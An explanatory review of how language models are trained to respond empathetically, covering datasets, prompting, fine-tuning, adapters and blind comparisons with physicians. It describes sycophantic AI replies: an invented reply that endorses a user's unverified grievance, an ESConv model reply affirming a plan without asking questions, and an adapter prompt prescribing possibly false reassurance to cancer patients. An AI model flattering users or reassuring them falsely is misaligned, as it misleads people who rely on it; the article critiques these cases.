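# Empathy training for language models: what it achieves and where it fails in emotional conversations

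## What empathy means in a language model and how it is trained

Empathy training adjusts a language model so that it answers emotional messages with warmth and understanding. A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing how probable each possible next token is given the text so far and then picking one. Developers first train the model on a very large body of writing, then train it further to behave as an assistant. Much of this later training shapes how the assistant comes across to users. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) notes that OpenAI trains its models to be "empathetic" and "engaging", Anthropic aims for a "warm relationship" with users, and companion services such as Replika design for friendship and romance. People increasingly turn to these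 systems for companionship and therapy, according to *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026).

It is harder to say exactly what the training improves, partly because "empathy" refers to several different things, and a method can strengthen one without changing the others.

### Kinds of empathy

Psychologists usually divide human empathy into components. *Empathy*, a handbook chapter by Zaki and Ochsner (2016), lists three. Experience sharing is taking on another person's bodily and emotional state, such as feeling distressed when a friend is distressed. Mentalizing is reasoning explicitly about what another person feels, intends or believes, based on outward signs and everyday theories about how situations produce feelings. Prosocial motivation is the drive to help. The more common names for these components are affective empathy,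 cognitive empathy and empathic concern, which is the wish that the other person fare well.

The components of empathy often work together, but a person can have one without another. Zaki and Ochsner note that people with psychopathy can often understand what others feel without sharing it, and that this skill can serve manipulation. Similarly, the psychologist Dan Batson writes in the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009) that a chess player or a negotiator takes the opponent's perspective in order to win. Batson also separates feeling *for* someone from feeling *as* they feel. An unconscious accident victim has no distress to share, yet a bystander can be concerned for them. On his account, the ultimate goal of concern is the other person's welfare. This is slightly awkward for anyone building a helpful assistant, because a concerned person should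 be expected to give less help where it would do long-term harm.

Machine-learning papers use the same words more loosely. Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, define affective empathy as generating a response that fits the other person's emotional state. A program can do that without feeling anything, so their definition doesn't imply that models have feelings. *Distilling Empathy from Large Language Models* (2025) stays closer to the psychological definitions and adds "compassionate empathy", which includes being moved to help, but it uses those definitions as instructions for rewriting text. Outsiders can test cognitive empathy most directly, by checking whether a model's reply changes in the right way when the person's situation or reasons change.

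Empathy can also be divided into separate steps. *Proxy patients' perceptions of genetic counselor empathy responses* (Bouchard, MacFarlane and colleagues, 2026) describes these steps using a model that Barrett-Lennard proposed for human conversation. One person senses the other's experience (empathic resonance) and puts that understanding into words (expressed empathy), which the other person may or may not perceive as understanding (received empathy). Then the cycle repeats. Researchers can measure the steps separately even in people. For example, *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) assesses felt empathy with questionnaires about the participant's own disposition and expressed empathy by scoring what the participant writes.

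Whether a language model can empathize is in doubt, so much of the research studies whether people perceive empathy in its replies. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, defines perceived empathy as the degree to which a user experiences a reply as emotionally aware and supportive, and adds that text can read as caring while the system that wrote it only predicts text. *Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic* (2024) assumes that AI does not and cannot have empathy, and studies what readers perceive instead. This approach is reasonable, but a high score for perceived empathy measures readers' reactions, and further evidence is needed to connect it to anything the model worked out about the person. Scores for expressed empathy have a similar limit, since schemes such as EPITOME grade the wording of replies for emotional reactions, interpretations and exploratory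 questions.

### Two senses of "underlying motivation"

When people ask whether a chatbot's empathy goes below the surface, they may be asking about the user or about the model.

The user's underlying motivation is the need, goal or intention behind a message, which the message may not state. Somebody who writes "I can't sleep again" may want sleep advice, company, or a way to start talking about a divorce. Counsellors call understanding such motivations advanced empathy, which Bouchard and colleagues describe as interpreting deeper and less obvious feelings. They contrast it with primary empathy, which picks up surface feelings. A researcher can test whether a model understands the user's motivation by asking the user what they wanted or by writing a test case with the goal fixed in advance.

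The model's underlying motivation, if the phrase applies at all, is whatever disposition produces its caring words. Candidates include a learned habit of following sad messages with sympathetic phrases, a tendency to produce whatever earned approval in training, and a more general disposition to further the user's welfare. Because any of these could produce the same sentence, researchers have to compare the model's behaviour across many situations or examine its internal computations to tell which one did.

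A system can be empathetic in one sense but not the other. It could infer exactly why a lonely person is writing and use that to keep them talking, much as Batson's negotiator uses perspective-taking. Another system could have a thoroughly benign disposition and still misread the message.

### Four ways to change a model's replies

The simplest way to make a model respond with more empathy is a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer places before the conversation. The prompt leaves the model's weights (the numbers set in training) unchanged, but it adds to the text from which the model computes its next token, which makes kinder continuations more probable. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) prints one such prompt, which contains instructions to hold a conversation at varying levels of cognitive and affective empathy, definitions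 of both with phrases like "perspective-taking" and "fellow feeling", and a reminder to answer the user's question as well. Prompting involves no mathematical optimisation, although a developer may try several wordings and keep the one whose output looks best. The definitions alone also don't determine how the model applies them, since it may respond to the words "perspective-taking" by reasoning about the user, or merely by writing "I can see why you feel that way".

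Supervised fine-tuning changes the model's weights. The developer collects example messages with example replies and trains the model to imitate the replies. For a message *x* and an example reply made of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, training lowers the sum of −log *p*(*yₜ* | *x*, *y*₁ … *yₜ*₋₁), which raises the probability of each token in the reply given everything before it. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) calls this a per-token update and says that it makes the model produce specific features of text more regularly. Training optimises for likeness to the examples, so the choice of examples matters a great deal. Ibrahim and colleagues define warmth as the degree to which a model's outputs lead users to infer positive intent. They made their examples by having a model rewrite existing replies in a warmer style while keeping the content. *Distilling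 Empathy from Large Language Models* uses a similar prompt to request a more empathetic reply that retains the "meaning, intention, and emotion" of the original.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes whole replies, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Training aims to raise the average reward *r*(*x*, *y*) over the model's own replies *y*, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The reward may come from a second model that imitates human preferences between replies, from a language model acting as judge, or from a simulated user. Lambert stresses that, unlike fine-tuning, this method scores the reply as a whole and also gives the model negative feedback on replies to avoid. He illustrates how this training shapes style with two answers to a user panicking about tomorrow's presentation. One briskly tells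 them to practise and stop overthinking, while the other calls the stress a normal reaction before suggesting one practice run and some rest. He also warns that the reward is at best a proxy for the real goal, and that training can over-optimise it. If raters grade a comforting reply as soon as they finish reading it, the reward reflects perceived empathy and not the reply's later effect on the user.

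Activation steering changes a model's activations, the lists of numbers its layers produce as it processes text, without changing its weights. In *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026) take 100 replies that show a given feature of supportive writing and 100 that lack it, average the activations at the final token in each group, and subtract one average from the other to get a direction *v*. During generation, they add a multiple of *v* to the activations at one layer, *h* ← *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength. They search only over the layer and the strength. The direction captures whatever distinguishes the two groups, so if human labels sorted the examples by their wording, it may well be a direction for wording.

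### Why imitation need not teach the inference

Fine-tuning on example replies rewards a model for inferring what someone is going through only where the example reply depends on it. The sentence "I'm so sorry, that sounds really hard" suits a bereavement, a redundancy, a failed exam or a quarrel with a neighbour. A model that produces it after every unhappy message will match a large share of the examples in a typical set of comforting replies, and fine-tuning will reward each match. Telling the bereavement from the quarrel would add little reward at that point in the reply, because the next words are the same.

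Some training examples are made by rewriting existing replies in kinder language. If the original reply misread the user, a rewriter that follows the instruction to keep its meaning and intention will also keep the misreading, and the model will then learn from it. These methods are surface-level because they are designed to change the wording of a reply but not the understanding of the user behind it.

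Imitation may still teach the inference in some cases. If a dataset pairs similar messages with different replies, and the difference follows from what each person needed, then predicting the reply well requires some estimate of the need. In *Kardia-R1*, Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2025) argue that fine-tuning aligns style but does little to teach adaptive reasoning about the person. They have the model write out its understanding of the user, its reasoning and the emotion it identifies before it replies, then add reinforcement learning with a judge that grades against explicit criteria. This looks like a more promising target than tone, but the written "understanding" is also text, and a model can learn to imitate plausible analysis just as it learns to imitate sympathy. Bollepally and colleagues ask whether empathetic output rests on structured representations of the user's emotions or on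 "the surface statistics of empathetic language".

### An invented example: the message to a sister

In a made-up case, a user writes that their sister has not called once in the five weeks since their mother's funeral. They have drafted a message telling her what they think of her, but it keeps coming out too soft, and they want help making it sharper.

One possible reply is: "I'm so sorry for your loss. Grief can be overwhelming, and everything you're feeling is valid. Be gentle with yourself, and consider talking to someone you trust." It uses emotional expression, validation and advice, three of the ten tactics of empathic writing that Gueorguieva and colleagues have catalogued. The reply isn't unkind, but it ignores the sister, the silence and the draft, and it would fit equally well if the user had asked how to cancel their mother's phone contract.

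A second reply engages with the request: "You have every right to be furious. She abandoned you when you needed her most, and she should hear it. Here's a version that won't let her off the hook." The user may like this one best, but it assumes a reason for the sister's not calling, and nobody in the conversation knows the reason. She may be callous, unable to speak about the death, or waiting for a call herself.

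A third reply reads: "Five weeks of silence from your sister, straight after losing your mum, sounds really painful. I can help you make this sharper. What are you hoping she'll do once she's read it?" It acknowledges the specific hurt without taking a position on the sister's reasons. It also asks what the user wants the message to achieve, because a user who wants a phone call needs a different message than a user who wants to end contact.

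The user's message contains a feeling (hurt and anger), a belief (the silence shows that she doesn't care) and a plan (send something harsh). Emotional validation means acknowledging that the feeling is real and understandable, which doesn't require endorsing the belief or the plan. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user when accuracy or the user's own interest calls for something else. The second reply becomes sycophantic when it treats the feeling as a reason to endorse the belief and then the plan. In ordinary speech, validation easily becomes sycophancy. Someone who says "You're not overreacting", which Gueorguieva and colleagues give as an example of validation, reassures the user about the feeling but also claims that the reaction is proportionate, which a stranger who has heard only one side of the story can't know.

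An assistant can sharpen the message without being sycophantic. Adults are free to send angry messages to their relatives, and if this user answers that they want to be heard and expect no reply, the assistant should help write something forceful. Asking more questions at that point would also be a failure to listen. The third reply doesn't prove understanding, since a developer could train a model to end every response with "What are you hoping will happen?" Whether the draft changes with the user's answer is better evidence.

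That test also applies to actual systems. The eight cases include training datasets, blind comparisons, therapy conversations and studies of model internals, and three questions apply to each. What did the researchers or developers train or test? What improved, and by whose measure? Did the system work out why the person was writing? High ratings alone can answer the second question, but the third requires a record of what the person wanted and some sign that the reply depended on it.

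## Teaching supportive wording by example: dialogue datasets, prompts and adapters

Chat models of the late 2010s learned mostly from internet conversation, where bad news can easily draw a joke or an insult. In *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models*, Rashkin, Smith and colleagues (2018) introduced EmpatheticDialogues, a dataset of conversations that people wrote to give these models supportive replies to imitate. Researchers still build on it.

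### EmpatheticDialogues

The team hired 810 US workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker picked one of 32 emotion words, such as "proud", "lonely" or "terrified", and wrote one to three sentences about a time they had felt that way. Two workers then chatted about the situation. The speaker told the story, and the listener replied without seeing the emotion word or the written description. The dataset has 24,850 of these conversations, averaging 4.31 messages each.

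Listeners had to infer the speaker's feeling from the story alone. But with only about two replies each, they had little chance to find out what the speaker wanted, and a speaker paid to recount an old episode may not have wanted anything. The listeners' vocabulary was also narrow. Their three most common content words were "sorry", "oh" and "hear", both in conversations labelled "sad" and in those labelled "devastated".

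Rashkin and colleagues started with models already trained to predict replies in 1.7 billion Reddit conversations. Some generated replies word by word, while others retrieved a reply from a stock of existing sentences. Crowd workers rated sample replies from 1 to 5 on how well they showed understanding of the speaker's feelings. Fine-tuning on EmpatheticDialogues raised the generative model's empathy rating from 2.31 to 3.25 and its relevance rating from 2.21 to 3.33. The human listeners' replies scored 4.19 for empathy. These are clear gains for about an hour of extra training, although the people who had told the stories did not rate the replies.

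The retrieval results suggest that much of the gain came from giving the model kinder sentences to choose from. The basic retrieval model scored 2.82 for empathy when it chose from Reddit sentences and 3.45 when it chose from EmpatheticDialogues sentences, without any further training. Fine-tuning then raised the score to 3.76, so the change of sentences accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement. In one sample, a parent writes that their son has failed his exams. A larger retrieval model, also without fine-tuning on the new data, picks a reply that expresses sympathy and the hope that "you could pull your grade up", which has the right tone but treats the parent as the one who failed.

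### Word overlap and emotion labels

Researchers often score such models by word overlap, usually with BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that a model's reply shares with the human reply in the dataset. This works badly for support because many different replies can be equally good. In the example of the message to the sister, "What are you hoping she'll do?" and "Do you want her to ring you?" serve much the same purpose but share almost no sequences. "I'm so sorry to hear that" will overlap with human replies throughout a dataset like EmpatheticDialogues.

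Fine-tuning raised the generative model's average BLEU score from 5.01 to 6.27. But when Rashkin and colleagues also added a predicted emotion word to the start of the model's input, the score fell to 4.36, lower than before any fine-tuning, while the empathy rating barely changed (3.25 to 3.16).

Emotion labels are more informative, and later systems use them in training. *Knowledge Bridging for Empathetic Dialogue Generation* (2020), for instance, trains its model with the speaker's emotion label and hides the label at test time. This partly teaches cognitive empathy, since training penalises the model for misreading a feeling. However, the label doesn't identify what the speaker needs. Two people can both be devastated by a divorce, but one wants to know how to tell the children and the other wants ten minutes of company.

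Accuracy on the emotion labels also predicts the quality of replies rather poorly. Yuan and colleagues tested models on conversations derived from EmpatheticDialogues. GPT-4o named the labelled emotion in 15% of cases, compared with 30% for a specialised system called ReflectDiffu. Yet a language model judging the replies gave GPT-4o 3.29 for empathy and ReflectDiffu only 1.81. Rashkin's team had found something similar when they added topic labels, from a classifier trained on newsgroup posts, in place of emotion labels. The topic labels did at least as well in both retrieval models (4.03 against 3.93 in the larger one, which is within the margin of error, and 3.72 against 3.44 in the smaller). The generative model did slightly better with emotion labels.

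### ESConv: labelling what the supporter is trying to do

In *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) argue that empathetic replies are only one part of emotional support, which should also explore the person's problem and help them cope with it. Their dataset, ESConv, has 1,053 conversations, far fewer than EmpatheticDialogues, but these average 29.8 messages and took about 23 minutes each. To become supporters, crowd workers took a tutorial and a test, which only 425 of 5,449 applicants passed. Help-seekers described their own problems, which were current in about three-quarters of the conversations.

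The tutorial adapts psychologist Clara Hill's theory of helping skills, which divides helping into exploration, insight and action. Liu and colleagues replaced insight with "comforting", because reinterpreting someone's behaviour and feelings is difficult and risky for inexperienced supporters. For the same reason they dropped "challenging", which means pointing out contradictions or irrational beliefs. These changes seem sensible for crowd workers, but they leave out of the dataset the skills closest to advanced empathy, which involves understanding what a person hasn't said.

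Supporters chose a strategy before writing each message, so every message has a strategy label. The largest categories are questions (21% of supporter messages), a catch-all that includes pleasantries (18%), affirmation and reassurance (16%) and suggestions (16%). The remaining categories are self-disclosure, reflection of feelings, restatement and information.

On average, help-seekers rated the intensity of their negative emotion at 4.04 out of 5 before the chat and 2.14 afterwards. Selection alone might explain some of this drop, since a fall of at least one point counted towards accepting a conversation into the dataset. The study also had no comparison group who talked about something else for 23 minutes.

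Liu and colleagues fine-tuned two small chat models, DialoGPT and BlenderBot. One version simply imitated the supporters' messages. Another, the "joint" model, first predicted a strategy *s* from the conversation so far, *x*, and then wrote a reply *y* to fit it:

*P*(*s*, *y* | *x*) = *P*(*s* | *x*) · ∏ *P*(*yₜ* | *x*, *s*, *y*₁ … *yₜ*₋₁)

With BlenderBot, the joint model scored slightly lower than plain imitation on a two-word version of BLEU, which measures word overlap (5.35 against 5.45). But when people chatted with both models about their own problems, 51 preferred the joint model's support, 34 preferred plain imitation, and the rest were ties. This result is suggestive, since it passed only a lenient significance threshold (p < 0.1). The joint model's advantage over BlenderBot without ESConv training was much larger, at 73 to 20.

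Users preferred the joint model by 56 to 36 over one that picked strategies at random, in the proportions found in the dataset. This is the comparison most relevant to the user's underlying motivation. Both models could use the same supportive strategies, so the difference presumably comes from choosing one that suits the moment. Whether to ask, reassure or advise depends on what the person needs, so a model that predicts the choice has to learn some of that relationship.

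The training makes limited use of the dataset, though. Help-seekers described their situation in a survey before the chat and rated the supporter's helpfulness during it, but the formula above includes neither the description nor the ratings. The researchers also cut each conversation into pieces of five messages, so the model learned each reply from only the four messages before it, even if the help-seeker had explained the real trouble ten messages earlier.

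In one of the published sample chats, a user is sad about a friend who drinks too much, says they need a way to make him stop, and wonders about cutting off contact for a while. The joint model selects "affirmation and reassurance" and replies, "I think it's a great idea! I would do it if I were you!" The user mentions only afterwards that they are tired of walking to the shop every day for the friend's drinks. This might have come out earlier if the model had asked a question instead. The user says they feel better at the end, so the conversation would count as a success on a mood rating.

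ESConv has nonetheless become a standard resource. *Before and After ChatGPT* (2026), a review of emotional-support systems, counted 330 citations of the dataset by June 2025 and described it as closely aligned with counselling practice. However, its replies ranked low in HEART, a 2026 comparison.

### Labels for causes and intentions

Developers can answer the complaint that imitation teaches only wording by labelling more than wording, such as strategies. Yuan and colleagues describe another dataset, ECC, which adds labels for the causes of emotions, people's intentions and outcomes to conversations in the style of EmpatheticDialogues. If a model has to state that someone is angry because a colleague took credit for their work, and that they want to confront the colleague, training penalises it for getting the reason wrong. The main limitation is that a person or another model must first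 infer the reason correctly.

Yuan and colleagues trained their own system, Kardia-R1, with reinforcement learning. The reward came from a language model that graded each reply on five criteria, including whether it identified the user's goal and addressed implicit as well as explicit emotional cues. This added little to the benefit of fine-tuning on example replies. On a seven-billion-parameter version of the Qwen model, fine-tuning raised relevance from 3.22 to 3.67, and reinforcement learning added a further 0.08. On the smallest model, Gemma-2B, relevance fell slightly. Three psychology experts tended to prefer Kardia-R1's replies to GPT-4o's, but they didn't compare them with replies from the version that had only been fine-tuned.

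### Empathetic expert adapters

A more recent approach adjusts the amount of empathy to the task. Shayegani, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *From Measurement to Expertise*, started from 672 real conversations between people and AI assistants. Participants stated beforehand how much empathy they wanted and rated afterwards how much they perceived. They wanted considerably more in distressing or personal situations than when learning a skill. Perceived empathy correlated with satisfaction (0.64).

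The researchers grouped the conversations into four types of task and trained an "expert adapter" for each. An adapter is a small set of extra weights attached to a model whose original weights stay fixed. To get enough examples, they had GPT-4o write opening questions and Llama-3-8B continue the conversations, playing both user and assistant. GPT-4o then wrote new assistant replies for the real and synthetic conversations, following a prompt that described the desired kind of empathy. The researchers trained the adapters to imitate these replies.

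The prompt for distressing situations gives a good idea of what the adapters learned. It puts validation before solutions, as participants had said they wanted. It also includes an instruction to always use calming phrases, such as "But don't worry, I am here to help you with this", and a recommendation to say that things aren't as bad as the user thinks. The situations it covers include a cancer diagnosis. Such reassurance is almost entirely a surface-level method, and it could be false for someone with a poor prognosis.

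To score the results, the researchers trained reward models that rate a conversation from 0 to 1. For each original conversation with participant rating *r*, the model also scores a version rewritten to be empathetic (*R*₊) and one rewritten to be unempathetic (*R*₋). Training combines the squared error in predicting *r* with two preference terms:

−log [*e*^(β*R*₊) / (*e*^(β*R*₊) + *e*^(β*r*) + *e*^(β*R*₋))] − log [*e*^(β*r*) / (*e*^(β*r*) + *e*^(β*R*₋))]

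Here β sets how much weight differences in score get. The first term pushes *R*₊ above the other two scores, and the second pushes the original's score above the unempathetic version's. The formula therefore ranks GPT-4o's empathetic rewrite above the original conversation even where the participant gave the original full marks.

The scores below compare each base model with no instructions, with the desired empathy pattern in a system prompt, and with an adapter.

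| Type of conversation | Llama-3 (8B): base / prompt / adapter | Phi-3 (3.8B): base / prompt / adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Distressing, social or personal | 0.27 / 0.66 / 0.87 | 0.22 / 0.49 / 0.77 |
| Learning skills | 0.41 / 0.64 / 0.79 | 0.37 / 0.43 / 0.69 |
| Work issues and career | 0.31 / 0.62 / 0.84 | 0.30 / 0.47 / 0.77 |
| Work assignments and writing | 0.42 / 0.61 / 0.80 | 0.33 / 0.47 / 0.71 |

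The adapters performed best in every case. Prompting helped Phi-3 much less than it helped Llama-3, especially for learning skills, which Shayegani and colleagues attribute to the smaller model's difficulty with long instructions. They also report that the average gap between desired and perceived empathy shrank from 0.49 to 0.12.

The adapters reproduce the chosen patterns, but these results are weak evidence that users would feel better understood. The same patterns shaped both the adapters' training examples and the reward models that scored their replies, and no people rated those replies. Even the 0.12 comes from a general reward model, whose predictions correlated only 0.43 with participants' ratings.

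The training takes into account how much empathy people said they wanted, which few other training methods do. But it applies that preference to a whole type of task, so someone who wants a brisk answer about chemotherapy gets the same adapter as someone who is terrified of it. The training data could also reflect individual needs, because GPT-4o saw the user's later messages while writing each reply and could anticipate what they would ask next. The researchers included those messages to keep conversations coherent, and they didn't test whether the adapters learned to anticipate anything from them.

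### The fading of prompted empathy

Shayegani and colleagues also found that empathy from a system prompt fades as a conversation gets longer. Across conversations of 2, 6 and 10 turns, the scores of prompted models shifted more than those of models with adapters, and Phi-3 shifted more than Llama-3. Their explanation is that a long prompt makes up a shrinking part of the model's context, and that each less empathetic reply joins that context and makes the next one less empathetic too. An adapter's weights, by contrast, act on every token, however long the conversation.

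The effect is plausible, and participants in the original conversations, who used other, mostly larger models, had complained that empathy was present early on but diminished later. However, the paper gives no rate of decline, and its models are small by current standards. Ibrahim and colleagues' Oxford experiment also includes a system-prompt test, but it focuses on factual accuracy.

Fading empathy may not always be bad, either. In the paper's worked example, a user with cancer has already received several sympathetic replies and asks how a type of immunotherapy works. The prompted model explains the treatment and then offers some comfort. The model with the adapter praises the user for educating themselves, explains the treatment, and adds reassurances such as "don't worry, I am here to help you". The researchers count the second reply as a success because the empathy persists, but a patient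 who wanted the explanation might find the prompted reply more considerate.

### Empathic prompting with facial expressions

All these methods rely on what the user types. *Empathic Prompting* (Stacchio, Ubaldi and colleagues, 2025) adds information from the user's face. A commercial program, FaceReader, estimates the user's emotion, its intensity, how pleasant it is and how aroused the person seems. The system adds a summary of three seconds of these estimates to the prompt, beside the message. Under its instructions, the model should respond to the words first and adjust its tone to the readings. If face and words conflict, it should gently mention this and ask about it. In an illustrative case, a user who looks sad says flatly that a picture of poverty stuck with them, and the model remarks on a touch of melancholy and asks if they'd like to explore it.

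This could help with needs that people don't put into words, mainly because the model asks instead of assuming. But a facial expression is evidence of a feeling, not of the reason for it. Even that evidence may be limited, since people in early trials often kept a neutral expression while reading or typing. And because the method uses only prompting, the model gets no training signal about whether it guessed correctly.

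The tests so far are very limited. To choose a model, Stacchio and colleagues wrote five conversations, 21 exchanges in total, with invented facial readings and had a language model grade the replies. The winner, DeepSeek-R1, scored 0.94 for empathetic support but 0.66 for following the system prompt, which included using the readings correctly. None of the four candidates reached the researchers' pass mark of 0.8 for following the prompt. Five people from the researchers' own lab then tried the system in short conversations. None used a version without the facial readings, so the pilot can't show whether the readings improved the conversations.

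## Blind comparisons: when AI replies are rated more empathetic than human ones

The training studies described so far mostly compare a model with an earlier version of itself. Other studies compare chatbot replies with human ones, usually without telling the raters who wrote which. Much of the evidence for the claim that AI is more empathetic than people comes from these comparisons. Most of them test general-purpose models such as ChatGPT, so they can't isolate the effect of empathy training.

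### ChatGPT and the physicians of Reddit

The best-known comparison, *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023), tested ChatGPT in its first weeks. It used 195 randomly chosen questions that verified physicians had answered on r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteer health professionals answer the public. The researchers pasted each question into a fresh ChatGPT session (running GPT-3.5) and removed giveaways such as "I'm an artificial intelligence" from its replies. Three health professionals then read each question with both replies in random order, chose the better reply, and rated each reply from 1 to 5 for quality and for "empathy or bedside manner".

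Evaluators preferred ChatGPT's reply to the physician's in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. 45.1% of ChatGPT's replies had an average empathy rating of 4 ("empathetic") or higher, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'. That version of ChatGPT used GPT-3.5, which is now outdated, but a later comparison found a similar pattern with newer models. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, assessors gave physicians' Reddit replies more negative ratings than replies from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on nine of ten criteria, including empathy.

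Some of the published replies make the 2023 empathy ratings look odd. One person had hit their head on a metal bar and asked whether to see a doctor. The physician listed eight warning signs and said to rush to the emergency room if any appeared within 24 hours. ChatGPT recommended a medical evaluation, explained concussion, gave its own list of signs and advised rest. Its reply contained almost no words of sympathy, yet it scored 4.67 for empathy against the physician's 2.33. The raters presumably took thoroughness as a sign of care. That isn't unreasonable, but it means the score covers more than empathetic wording.

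Another person had found a lump, feared cancer, and asked whether to go to an emergency department, go to a walk-in centre or make an appointment. The physician said it wasn't an emergency and told them to take the first available appointment. ChatGPT said that any of the three might be reasonable, depending on the symptoms, and added that the vast majority of such lumps are benign. All three raters preferred ChatGPT's reply, though the physician's was more useful if the person mainly wanted a decision rather than reassurance. The study can't show which they wanted, because the people who asked the questions didn't rate the answers.

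ChatGPT's replies were also about four times as long, averaging 211 words against the physicians' 52. Ayers and colleagues checked whether this mattered by looking only at longer physician replies. The preference for ChatGPT fell to 71.4% when the physician's reply was above the median length and to 62.0% when it was in the longest quarter. That quarter starts at 62 words, so even this check compares replies of very different lengths.

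Ayers and colleagues also acknowledge that the raters were coauthors of the paper, that nobody had validated the rating scales, and that nobody checked accuracy separately. The missing accuracy check matters because *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, which tested ChatGPT on difficult medication queries from health professionals, found factual errors in its replies three to eight times as often as in physicians' replies.

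### Pooled results from later studies

By late 2024 there were enough similar comparisons to combine. Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, found 15, of which 13 favoured AI. The human side included surgeons, nurses, mental health professionals and staff who handle patient complaints. Because the studies used different scales, the reviewers converted each result into a standardised mean difference:

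*d* = (mean AI rating − mean human rating) / standard deviation of the ratings

Across the 13 studies with usable data, *d* was 0.87 (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20), which Howcroft and colleagues equate to about two points on a ten-point scale. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen AI reply would outscore a randomly chosen human one about 73% of the time.

The two exceptions both come from dermatology. In one, by Reynolds, physicians rated dermatologists' replies as more empathetic than ChatGPT's. Lay raters also scored the dermatologists higher, but the difference was not significant. In the other, by Li, coders counted empathetic phrases in transcripts instead of giving an overall impression. The clinicians used more empathetic phrases in total, although the medical model Med-PaLM 2 used more expressions of compassion.

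A second review, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026), reports an even larger pooled effect of 1.02, but from only four studies. Five of its six direct comparisons of AI and physician replies favoured AI, and the sixth showed no significant difference in empathy. The review provides only weak independent confirmation, because both reviews include the Reddit study and at least one other.

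### What the raters could judge

Howcroft and colleagues judged the risk of bias to be serious in six studies and moderate in the other nine. Fourteen of the 15 studies used an unvalidated measure of empathy, often a single question such as "How empathetic or friendly is the response?" A high score could reflect good manners, an accurate reading of the person's fears, or just a helpful answer.

The exception, Maida's study of ChatGPT and neurologists, used the Consultation and Relational Empathy scale (CARE), a validated ten-item questionnaire on topics such as listening, understanding and shared decisions. ChatGPT scored 1.38 points higher than the neurologists on a scale from 10 to 50, or about 3% of the range. In the Reddit study, it led by 1.5 points on a scale from 1 to 5, or nearly 40% of the range. The studies differ in other ways too, so the questionnaire may not explain the whole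 gap, but single questions may exaggerate ChatGPT's advantage.

The choice of raters also affects the results. Most studies used clinicians, students or "patient proxies", meaning people who have the relevant illness but are reading a reply to someone else. Proxies can judge whether a reply sounds kind, but they have to guess what the person who asked was hoping for. In a lupus study by Xu, rheumatologists rated ChatGPT's Chinese replies as more empathetic than those of other rheumatologists, while patients saw no reliable difference. For the English replies, patients rated ChatGPT's as more empathetic and rheumatologists saw no reliable difference.

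Reply length is a recurring factor in these comparisons. When Soroudi compared ChatGPT with plastic surgeons and their colleagues, medical students gave its full-length replies higher empathy ratings, but its brief replies had no significant advantage. Schulz, Adämmer and colleagues (2026), in *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication*, asked 224 people in Germany to compare a physiotherapist's 55-word answer with a 290-word answer from ChatGPT. ChatGPT's answer had numbered sections and specific exercises, while the physiotherapist's only recommended a back care programme. Of the participants, 85.7% rated ChatGPT higher for empathy and 86.6% rated it higher for comprehensibility. These similar figures suggest that people formed one overall impression and applied it to every question. All participants also saw the same single case, with the physiotherapist's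 answer first.

Finally, the raters in all these studies judged only text. A written reply leaves out a physician's voice, expression and pauses, as well as any question they might have asked before giving advice. The findings therefore apply only to written exchanges, although those are a growing part of medicine and the usual setting for a chatbot.

### Validation and practical help

If the advantage isn't only due to length, emotional validation may be one cause. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, a replication of the Reddit study with online participants as raters, coders found more validation in the chatbot's replies than in the physicians'. But they also found more active listening, more praise for seeking help, clearer structure and less hurry, so any of these could be responsible.

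A team from the universities of Manchester and Durham tested some of the explanations in five experiments, which the psychologists Sarah Walker and Belen Lopez-Perez describe in CNA's *AI can be more comforting than a person*. In one, 390 participants imagined a situation involving anger, sadness or fear, then read a supportive message without knowing whether a person or a language model wrote it. They rated the AI messages as more supportive for anger and fear, but the ratings didn't reliably differ for sadness. The emotional effects were also inconsistent. In the fear scenario, AI messages made people calmer than human messages did but didn't reduce their fear any further.

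In another experiment, explicitly acknowledging and validating the recipient's feelings did not explain why emotions improved more after AI messages. Two more experiments provided better evidence for what the team calls "actionable support", meaning specific and realistic suggestions. Messages with such suggestions were more comforting and improved some emotions, whether a person or a model had written them. Human messages that offered comparable help did as well as the AI ones.

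This is a problem for surface-level empathy methods, because a developer who trains a model to write "that sounds really hard" more often may be reinforcing something that had little effect. The finding is limited, though, because the participants read short messages about imagined situations, and Walker and Lopez-Perez give no effect sizes. Validation might also help people feel understood without making them feel better.

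Practical help is harder for a model than validation, because a suggestion has to fit the situation. But when everybody imagines the same frightening event, one sensible suggestion will suit most of them. Real users' situations vary more. In the example of the message to a sister, the right help depends on what the user wants from her. Walker and Lopez-Perez recommend asking whether someone wants advice before giving any, and cite a 2024 study in which too many suggestions could make people feel less heard.

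### The effect of an AI label

Blind comparisons hide the source of a reply, but chatbot users nearly always know they are talking to a machine. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) describes an experiment by Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) that separates the effect of a reply's text from the effect of its label. Participants wrote about a difficult situation in their own lives and received a reply from a person or an AI, with a label that was sometimes false. AI-written replies did better on every measure, including feeling heard and understood, but replies labelled as AI did worse than those labelled as human.

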